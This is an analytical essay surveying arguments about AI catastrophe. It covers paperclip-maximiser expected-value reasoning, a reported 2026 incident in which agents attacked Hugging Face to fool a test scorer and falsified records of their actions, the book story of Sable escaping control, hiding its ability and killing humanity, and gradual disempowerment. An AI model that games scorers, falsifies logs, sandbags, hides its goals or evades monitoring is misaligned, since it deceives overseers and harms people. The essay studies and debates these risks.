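| Bounded value, as above | 0.5 | 0.1 | Leave alone |
| Chance of success rises to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Seize |
| A failed attempt still leaves a billion clips | 0.5 | 0.55 | Seize |
| People will probably (0.9) switch it off before it makes any clips | 0.05 | 0.1 | Seize |
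| Value reaches one half at 10¹² clips, not 10⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1 | Seize |

The bounded agent is safe only while its chance of success stays below about one half. Engineers who tested it while it was weak would never see it make an attempt, and they could then make it dangerous by improving its abilities without changing its goal. Punishing failed attempts and reliably rewarding cooperation both make an attempt less attractive, while a plan to switch the agent off soon makes one more attractive. In the last row the agent's goal is also bounded, but a billion clips achieve very little of it, so a bound helps only if the agent can achieve a good part of its goal peacefully.

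All six rows also assume that the agent has one stable goal, can estimate its chances and always picks the option with the highest expected value. Several of the main objections concern whether real systems would be like this.

### Objections and replies

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Ratio* in 2022 that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general, human-like intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis relies on the narrower skill of finding means to an end. A machine with the broad kind might reflect on its goal of making paperclips and abandon it, while it is less clear that a machine with only the narrow kind could outwit everyone. The narrow sense is common in discussions of AI. Müller himself, in *Ethics of Artificial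 Intelligence* (2020), described intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps a system reach its goals.

The usual reply is that a machine could escape control just by being good at finding ways to achieve its goals. To plan around people, it would need an accurate model of them, including how they reason about right and wrong, but it would not need to share their conclusions. It could also reflect on its goals and decide to keep them, since a paperclip maximiser would expect to make fewer paperclips if it gave up that goal. This reply shows that such a machine is possible, but not that a real one would have such fixed goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) points out that Bostrom's defence of the thesis supposes only that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals.

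Moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about right and wrong, sometimes expect a superintelligence to discover those facts and become benevolent. Bostrom replied with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, scheduling all his surgery for Tuesdays. A machine might likewise be brilliant at achieving its goals but lack whatever makes moral facts motivating. Realists can answer that such machines would be rare. Even if they are right, it would be unwise to rely on this before anyone has seen a superintelligence. The moral facts also might not favour people, and a perfectly moral machine might decide that other minds could make better use of the Earth.

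Dmitri Gallow accepted orthogonality for the sake of argument and tested instrumental convergence. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), he supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random and used decision theory to work out which choices this made more likely. He found a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve present desires and to keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the case for catastrophe gets at best weak support. The tendency to keep choices open resembles what Turner and colleagues had proved, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Defenders of Bostrom can reply that nobody will give a superintelligence random desires, and that companies want AI to accomplish large things in the physical world, most of which are easier with more resources.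 This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on which goals training produces, and theorems about random goals can't settle that question.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related objection to arguments that count possible goals. Someone might argue, for example, that a trained AI will probably have a bad goal because very few possible goals are good for people. Belrose and Pope pointed out that similar counting would predict that neural networks never work, because far more networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than learn the general pattern. Yet training regularly finds the ones that generalise. Defenders replied that they had never meant to count every possibility equally, and that training favours simple solutions, many of which might be bad. Neither side can get far by counting, because both need to know what training favours, which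 is mostly a matter for experiments.

### Whether language models maximise anything

Language models gave many people a further reason to doubt the thought experiment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that for about five years critics treated the paperclip maximiser as obsolete. They argued that a language model predicts the next piece of text, which in practice means imitating people, and that a model imitating a nice person will be nice.

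In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias and variance. A model's error is pure bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, as you would expect from a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it picks different wrong answers at random. They called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

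This share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, whether they were answering science questions, repairing software or answering questions about AI safety. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their ability to identify the minimum improved faster than their ability to move steadily towards it. The results suggest that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than a determined pursuit of paperclips.

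Hägele and colleagues add a theoretical reason. Among all systems that change over time, those that optimise one fixed quantity have "measure zero", meaning that a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. This is true, but it doesn't show that AI systems are unlikely to be optimisers, because nobody picks AI systems at random. Working chess programs are also extremely rare among possible programs, and engineers write them because people want them. Companies want AI that can keep working towards a result for days, so they put a lot of effort into training AI to do that.

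The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, where the developers had rewarded more or less what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the reward itself is wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Bostrom's factory is close to that case. Error-incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that is random, so it could rise because random mistakes increased while dangerous, consistent ones stayed as frequent as before.

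Astral Codex Ten takes its reply to the critics from *AI 2027*. Companies train newer models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for success on long tasks such as coding and hacking. On this view, imitation made early models harmless for a while, but training for success brings back the problem of an agent that pursues its goal too well. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in models trained by reinforcement learning. In one early experiment, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. That fits Bostrom's list, but it was a single case in an artificial test, and the model could easily have picked up the behaviour from stories about AI in its training data.

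### Agents that wanted a passing score

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is better evidence, because nobody designed it to test the theory. OpenAI had given thousands of AI agents a hacking test in which each had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

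According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most people had at first assumed that the agents were looking for the answers, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce them. The agents believed, however, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

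The incident resembles the thought experiment because the agents did serious harm in pursuit of a goal that had nothing to do with the victim. To them, Hugging Face was only a place where they might find useful information. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. They were targeting the scorer, but people relied on the same records. The agents therefore misled human readers more or less as a side effect, which is the sort of harm the argument from indifference predicts.

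Some commentators thought "rogue" was the wrong word. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, said the models had not developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, replied that a paperclip maximiser has no agenda of its own either, and is dangerous because it pursues the objective people gave it. ndurner, in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, passes on a more careful version of Buckley's point, that the agents were "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned", because they pursued the goal OpenAI had set but used forbidden methods. This distinction is useful, but it does not quite fit the impossible tasks, which the agents could not pass honestly. In those tasks, the agents' goal of passing differed from OpenAI's goal of finding out whether an agent could exploit a certain flaw.

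In other ways the agents were unlike a paperclip maximiser. Cotra, who also took part in the investigation, was struck by how willing they were to help one another (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Some ended their own runs early and risked failing so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this. Bostrom did expect software to care little about the survival of any one copy, but only where the sacrifice served the copy's own goal. These agents may have come to care about the group's success, or they may have been imitating how people behave in teams.

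The agents also disagreed with each other. According to the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Those that joined had limited aims. ndurner quotes the researcher Herbie Bradley, who says that cheating on a test does not imply the more dangerous tendencies in Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory, such as resisting correction and gathering resources without limit. Some agents did look for login details and shared computing resources, but apparently for use on the test. The worked example suggests that the agents may also have shown restraint because their tasks were short. Agents whose tasks end within days have little use for the world's resources, so their restraint is weak evidence about what agents with longer tasks would do.

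The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so they had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they called these tools often unreliable. Their explanation of the agents' motives also relies on the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain their actions. The investigators could not say how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents. Researchers could also remove parts of that data, train again and see whether the behaviour goes away. If it did, developers would have a practical way to prevent this kind of cheating, and there would be some evidence to help settle the dispute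 about what training favours.

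## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a story told to illustrate an outcome

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, also focuses mainly on what training favours. The book presents the argument from indifference to a general audience and reached the New York Times bestseller list. The first part argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The second tells a story in which an AI called Sable does so, and the third calls for an international halt.

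### How training could produce strange goals

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) fairly summarizes the argument. To build a modern AI, engineers set up billions of numbers, called weights, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts all the weights to improve the AI's results. Nobody can read the finished weights and say what the AI will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot tell from its DNA how it will behave.

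The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI that succeeds at hard tasks will act as if it wants things. The chess program Stockfish defends its queen and sets traps, and in that sense it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.
2. Training rewards behaviour. It does not check which goal produced the behaviour, so the AI may end up wanting something its developers never intended.
3. The difference may stay hidden until the AI is powerful enough to have new options.
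4. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the world's resources, and no reason to spare the people who depend on them.

The main evidence for the second step is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, so humans evolved a taste for sweetness. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains, sweetness was a good enough guide to energy until people came across sucralose, which is sweet but provides none. Someone who knew only that selection favoured eating energy-rich food would be unlikely to have predicted that people would drink diet drinks.

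The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander lists the versions in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unrealistically simple, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat delightedly all day. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds those. In the third, it likes certain meaningless strings of text even more than conversation. In the last, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have guessed. To keep its makers happy while it is weak, Mink tells them that it wants good conversations with people.

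### The story of Sable

Sable belongs to a company called Galvanic. It has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of English, and becomes more capable the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics. The book estimates that a person would need 14,000 years to think an equivalent number of words.

Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using methods that worked on earlier models. During the run, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that an alarm fails to go off. Sable decides to get free. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. Copies of it escape Galvanic's control, collect money and human helpers, and start a pandemic. Governments and companies then give it more and more computing power because they need its help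 with treatments.

Sable is slowed down for much of the story because it is not sure that a more intelligent successor would share its goals. Good gave a similar reason in 1962 for thinking that a selfish machine might not replace itself. Sable becomes a true superintelligence only after solving this problem. It then kills people directly, or they die because its industry makes the Earth too hot to live on.

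The video series AI in Context later retold the story in 40 minutes. According to the series' *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the video's Sable has no long-term memory, reasons in ordinary text, and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The makers wanted Sable to resemble current language models, and they argue that a risky scenario may not need a major design breakthrough.

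### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made in the story may seem plausible, but after a few such choices the whole path becomes very unlikely. They say the outcome can still be easier to predict than the path, "because many paths lead to the same destination". They call predicting the outcome an easy call and predicting the path a hard one. In AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), the one easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

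This type of reasoning is legitimate. A chess beginner can use it to predict that a grandmaster will beat them without guessing the moves. To be equally confident about superintelligence, we would need to know what would make nearly every path lead to extinction.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a hostile superintelligence could try 20 independent ways of taking over, each with a 20% chance of success. At least one would work about 99% of the time, so a critic who showed that one of them was impossible would barely lower the risk. But all 20 depend on the AI having goals that leave people out, and on nobody correcting this in time. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the overall risk is just under 50%, and adding more ways to take over cannot raise it above 50%.

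The two versions of Sable differ in how the AI thinks and copies itself, but in both, nobody catches the misaligned AI before it is too late. The retelling is therefore some evidence that the book's exotic technology is unnecessary for the outcome, but it is no evidence that people would fail to notice a misaligned AI. In "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book offers no theory that data could refute. That is too strong, since experiments could show that training reliably produces the goals developers intend. But it is reasonable to ask authors who will not defend any particular path what they would expect to see along the way if they were wrong.

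### Wells and the atomic bomb

In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title's question with the example of H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which described bombs that ran on nuclear energy. Wells's bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once, but he had the general idea. In 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging the United States to build such a bomb before Germany did. If Roosevelt had read about the idea in Wells's novel, he might have dismissed the letter as science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets", so people should judge an idea on its own terms.

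This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the book because it sounds like a film, but it doesn't do much to answer the stronger complaint that the evidence is thin. By the time Roosevelt got the letter, physicists had split uranium atoms in the laboratory and could calculate how much energy this released. Wells is also one success picked from a very large number of stories, and many of the inventions in those stories never appeared.

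The same page calls it a fairly easy prediction that, in the very long run, somebody will put most of the matter in the universe to use. Even if that is right, the page allows that the somebody could be our descendants, so the prediction does not make extinction easy to predict.

### Whether evolution is a good comparison

Critics attacked the comparison with evolution long before the book came out. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argued that evolution could only shape the genome, which then had to build a brain that learned for itself. AI developers train the whole system directly, so they should have much finer control over what it learns. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, set clever tests and make changes. Will MacAskill makes a similar point in his review, and adds that developers can at least partly look inside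 the AI and can train away a desire for power. Paul Christiano has suggested that selective breeding is a closer comparison, since people who wanted tame dogs bred from the tamest and mostly got what they wanted.

Defenders of the book reply that it uses evolution only to show that the relation between what a mind is trained on and what it ends up wanting is complicated. The claim that nobody could fix the resulting problems depends on further premises. Some problems might appear only after an AI had thought for a long time about its own goals, or had designed other AIs. Dog breeders also never have to worry about what a dog would do if it could run the country, but AI developers do, and nobody can realistically test an AI in that position.

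Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe how evolution and gradient descent differ, and think the differences make matters worse. Their page *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little for a complete guide to lying, so it was simpler for evolution to make people who really were friendly and honest, at least some of the time, than people who could fake it in every situation. A model with 405 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1, can store roughly a thousand times as much as a genome. Gradient descent can therefore teach it an enormous number of friendly things to say without making it friendly, just as a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

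This reply is ingenious, but it weakens the original evidence. If gradient descent is so different that it would not produce human kindness, then the human taste for sucralose is also weaker evidence of what it would produce. More room for detail could also help a developer trying to train the right behaviour in many situations. Experiments on AI systems are better evidence than either comparison. The agents in the Hugging Face incident pursued a passing score, which their developers had not intended, but that goal is close to what training rewards and much less alien than anything Mink ends up wanting.

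### The sudden jump

Alexander thinks AI is dangerous, and puts the chance of disaster below 25%, but he disliked the story. He calls Sable's ability to become much more intelligent by running on more chips a "deus ex machina". This ability turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI becomes dangerous at a particular moment. If Yudkowsky and Soares believe in such a jump, he writes, they should argue for it, because it is their main difference from more moderate people who worry about AI. Even *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against another reviewer, says Alexander's review did a reasonable job of exploring the disagreements.

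Clara Collier, the reviewer it answers, wrote in *More Was Possible* that the book was "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier work and did not fully explain its premises. The jump in AI capability is a good example. People who expect one often point to humans, who were an unremarkable species of ape for a long time and then took over the planet. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains this differently. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died, and progress took off once people could pass enough of it on. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, so they have no similar gain left to make.

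That explanation is plausible, but it may still allow a smaller jump. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with amnesia, who remember their training but not yesterday's conversation. If better memory let AI systems build on what they learned at work, they might still make some of the gain that humans made by passing on knowledge. Sable has this kind of memory, but the book does not use it to answer the objection.

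The book's supporters can also defend its argument without assuming a sudden jump in ability. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI too weak to kill anyone is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on tests of weaker systems to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. One possible reason is that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly while its ability grows slowly, as with the paperclip maker whose goal was bounded. But this applies only to an AI that already has bad goals and hides them. If developers can find and correct such goals in weaker systems, slow progress gives them more chances to do so.

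### Warnings and corrections

Galvanic gets very few of those chances. Kraus finds the rest of the story's world even less believable. It has no meaningful regulation, intelligence agencies blame Sable's hacking on people, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He also says Galvanic does "no real safety testing", which is a little unfair because its safeguards had worked on earlier models. Kraus suggests that companies could have cheaper AI systems watch powerful ones, and that billions of other AI agents might exist by then, some of them on people's side. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, has a related concern. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he thinks the book explains the basic risk better than anything else written for the public, but he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone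 builds a superintelligence.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models within the month, which supports Kraus on one point. But those agents were far less capable than Sable, so the case is only modest evidence about a more careful system.

*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the book's website, argues that extra time would help only if people used it to change course. Governments could make laboratories check orders for dangerous DNA and improve internet security, but a superintelligence would find another way to act. Any channel through which it could do good would also let it do harm. The page concludes that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

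This may well be true of a superintelligence, but Sable is not one for most of the story. It hides, passes up a famous proof and waits because people could still stop it. Better security and closer monitoring would matter most during that period. If Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a different Sable would have found another route, they need to explain why it would nearly always succeed while it was still vulnerable.

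### How certain anyone can be

Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature while nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before anyone builds one. MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%.

*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a reader has to accept a series of hopeful claims to feel safe, and that anyone less than 90% confident that all of them are true should accept at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill responded that the book does not argue for a 10% chance. He is right, since its title says that everyone dies. Another review, also titled *Book Review*, proposes "everyone (probably) dies" as more accurate, but still concludes that building a superintelligence under present conditions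 would be very unwise.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025), an academic response to the book, uses the term "cognitive indifference" for a superintelligence that manages the planet's resources without regard for human existence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane take the possibility seriously but call the book's claims speculative, because nobody has observed an AI improving itself on its own. They also object that the mystery of how AI models work does not prove that the models have a strategy. This second objection does not address the book's argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares mention the mystery mainly to show that developers cannot check an AI's goals, which would be a problem even if most AIs turned out to have no dangerous ones.

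### What the halt depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty halting further progress in AI. As Alexander describes the plan, inspectors would monitor any large collection of AI chips, and people without a licence could own only a few. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, since otherwise a few chips would eventually be enough. Its members would enforce it against other countries, with military strikes on data centres as a last resort, even under threat of nuclear war. The halt would last for decades, and people might use the time to enhance human intelligence so that somebody could solve the problem.

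Alexander thinks major countries could enforce such a treaty if they all wanted it, as they have done with other weapons, but he wishes the book had said more about how to make them want it. The book's main suggestion is that leaders announce they would stop if the others did, which at least addresses the fear of falling behind that made Vinge doubt any ban.

The story does not strengthen the case that AI is dangerous, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not claim that it does. The argument from training could justify a halt even if the risk were 10%, provided that milder measures would not reduce that risk much. MacAskill granted that this position was logically possible but said he knew nobody who held it. He favours trying many measures at once, and compares relying on a moratorium to putting all one's eggs in one basket.

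The dispute over the halt is therefore largely about whether milder measures would work. They look hopeless in the Sable story because its authors decided that the alarm would fail, no government would notice and nobody would get a second try. The authors also give reasons outside the story for expecting this, but those reasons are strongest for a full superintelligence, which Sable becomes only near the end. A reader who accepts the argument but doubts the story's timing has good reason to want slower progress, stricter testing and a treaty ready to sign, but less reason to think the halt must begin at once.

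## Accelerando and gradual disempowerment: displacement by an economy

Sable is a single machine with its own goals, so somebody could in principle find it and switch it off. In *Accelerando* (2005), by the British novelist Charles Stross, people instead lose their place to an economy that nobody runs. Automated companies and enhanced minds trade so much better than ordinary people that ordinary people end up with almost nothing to trade. Twenty years later, a group of AI researchers argued that everyday competition could produce a similar result without a sudden jump in AI ability.

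### How people drop out of the economy in *Accelerando*

*Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century. Stross drew on his time as a programmer at a fast-growing company during the dot-com boom. Most of the changes in the book result from deals that suit the people making them.

The early changes concern legal status. Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas, hears from uploaded lobsters, whose nervous systems now run as software. They want to get away from people, and he finds them work in space. The deal sets a precedent for the rights of artificial minds. People also give AIs their own companies, because a company, unlike a program, counts as a legal person.

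People then extend their minds with software, and some run copies of themselves on computers. Manfred's daughter Amber sends a copy of herself out of the solar system in a ship the size of a drinks can. By the 2070s, a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 allocates resources so much better than markets that capitalism collapses. Unmodified people cannot compete with the minds that use Economics 2.0.

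To meet the demand for computing power, machines take apart Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon and turn them into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. The Earth survives for now, like a historic building in an industrial park. Jupiter will take much longer to dismantle, because lifting its mass into orbit would take centuries even with the Sun's entire energy output.

Amber's copy comes home after 28 years and finds she is bankrupt. The original Amber had stayed behind, married, run up debts and died. The law makes copies liable for each other's debts, to stop people from dying temporarily to escape their creditors, and compound interest accrues while a traveller is away. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they ruin her. A son she has never met now owns her ship several times over.

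By then many people live in floating cities on Saturn. They call the minds that now occupy the inner planets the "Vile Offspring", though these minds bear them no grudge. Stross has compared the people in the book to the dodo, which was slow and good to eat. Amber campaigns for everyone to leave the solar system but loses the election to those who would rather stay.

She had already seen where this might lead. On her journey she visited an enormous computer built around another star. Its builders had vanished, and their companies were using conscious minds as money. She thinks complex systems for allocating resources will eventually allocate people too: "if you don't jump to get out of their way, they'll reallocate you."

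The weak point in the mechanism is Economics 2.0, which Stross never explains. Perhaps he could not, since it belongs to minds beyond Vinge's wall. Readers see it only through lawsuits and bailiffs. The book also has a traditional schemer, the family's robot cat, which turns out to be a superintelligence that manipulates them for decades, but the displacement does not depend on it.

### A worked version with copied minds

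The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Vinge in 1998, tried to describe such an economy in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Hanson assumed engineers would learn to make ems before other human-level AI, then applied ordinary economics to the result.

The main effect is on wages. Suppose an em costs one dollar an hour to run and does the work of a good lawyer. An employer can make as many copies as it likes, so competition drives a lawyer's wage down to about a dollar an hour, which a human cannot live on. Competition also selects the workers, so most ems are copies of a few extremely productive people. Many exist only long enough to finish a task.

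Hanson expected humans to leave the workforce and live on their investments, which would do very well in an economy that might double every month. Anyone without investments would depend on charity. He explained the step that Stross left vague, but his assumption that the new workers would be emulated human brains looks less likely than it did. By 2026 companies had made very capable AI by training it on data, while nobody had emulated a human brain. His reasoning about wages still holds because it applies to any worker an employer can copy cheaply, but readers can no longer take comfort in the idea that the new workers would be human minds.

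### Why the economy, culture and the state serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the word "alignment" from AI systems to whole institutions. An institution is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People maintain this alignment partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of it exists because institutions cannot work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could run without them.

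In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. If AI did nearly all the work, less of the money would reach workers, and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers want.

This displacement can happen without any company intending it. A firm whose managers check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. An employer can copy a trained AI in minutes, while a person needs years of training, and employing one involves payroll taxes and safety rules. People also stop training for professions they expect to lose, which makes employers more dependent on AI. In a simple model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse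 before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe from displacement.

The argument about culture starts from the view that ideas and customs spread from person to person. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read could spread an idea without that limit. The example is Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. This part of the argument has the weakest evidence. Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining, and companies now usually train their models not to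 behave that way.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. If AI replaced human police and soldiers, citizens might also lose the protection of having people in those jobs who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law as well, citizens might need an AI just to find out what their rights were.

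Influence among the economy, the state and public opinion can work against people as easily as for them. The state might restrain the economy, and public opinion might restrain the state, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both lawmakers and popular taste. A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it more vulnerable to any influence AI had already had on public opinion.

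Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction but do not estimate the probability. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is an additional 50% chance that people gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that kills them all, most likely by mid-century. The mechanism itself does not imply any particular number.

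### Whether owning the machines would be enough

People could be displaced even though the profits of AI companies belong to human shareholders, if AI-run businesses that no person owns grew faster than people's wealth. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while these businesses start with 1% and grow by 30% a year. The two hold equal wealth after about 22 years. After 40 years people are seven times as rich as they were, but they own only 2% of all wealth. If the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, they can afford only about a fiftieth as much land as before.

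All of this follows from the gap between the two growth rates. People who owned shares in the fast-growing businesses would keep up, as Hanson's investors do. Kulveit and colleagues answer with the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example illustrates relative disempowerment well, but it does little to support the absolute kind, because the aristocrats remained well fed.

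The calculation also assumes that a business can exist without a human owner. The law in *Accelerando* allows this early on, but a real legislature could refuse. If it did, and a few thousand people owned the AI companies, most of humanity might still lose its influence to those owners. For everyone to lose control, the owners would also have to lose control of their companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because AI labour would be too fast, extensive and complicated for anyone to supervise. That is plausible for daily operations, but owners might still be able to keep a few large decisions for themselves, such as how much of the profit to pay out.

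Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. So a state does not automatically abandon its citizens when it finds another source of money. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so oil has removed only a small part of the dependence on citizens that AI might remove.

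### Whether AI advisers could warn people

If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where all this was heading, and an honest system would tell them. This is a serious objection because it suggests that aligning individual AI systems would solve much of the larger problem.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can drift even while every AI follows its instructions. An AI adviser might correctly tell a chief executive that companies are making people dispensable, but it would also have to tell her that if she alone keeps her human staff, a competitor will take her customers. She would understand the problem and still be unable to escape it by herself, as is generally true of countries in an arms race.

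The reply is weaker if the advisers can also negotiate. Many traps of this kind persist because thousands of parties need a lot of time and money to agree and to check that the others are complying, and capable AI could greatly reduce both. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. These would help most if ordinary people had delegates as good as those of large companies, and if someone other than the manufacturer could check whose interests they served. They would also have to start negotiating while people still had something to bargain with.

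### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Jedlička objects that these scenarios show people hardly resisting. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. People form opinions about a new technology, organise around them and fight. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023, and opponents have since gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

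Jedlička imagines society splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and a resistance of people it has displaced. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI. It could happen before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union might protect workers, and the Chinese Communist Party would keep tighter control over how companies use AI.

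He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and the proposed American ban on superintelligence shows that opposition has already reached Congress. But his examples give little reason to expect the resistance to win. He grants that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and the British government used soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss revolt, and expect AI surveillance and AI police to make it harder. If they are right, people would have much more leverage before those systems were in place than afterwards.

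*Gradual Disempowerment* already addresses the point about different countries. If some countries limit AI to protect their citizens and others do not, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Cautious countries would then face pressure to loosen their limits. Conflict could also reduce people's influence, because a government that feared its own population would have another reason to automate its police. Jedlička's critique is therefore a better argument against disempowerment being gradual than against it happening.

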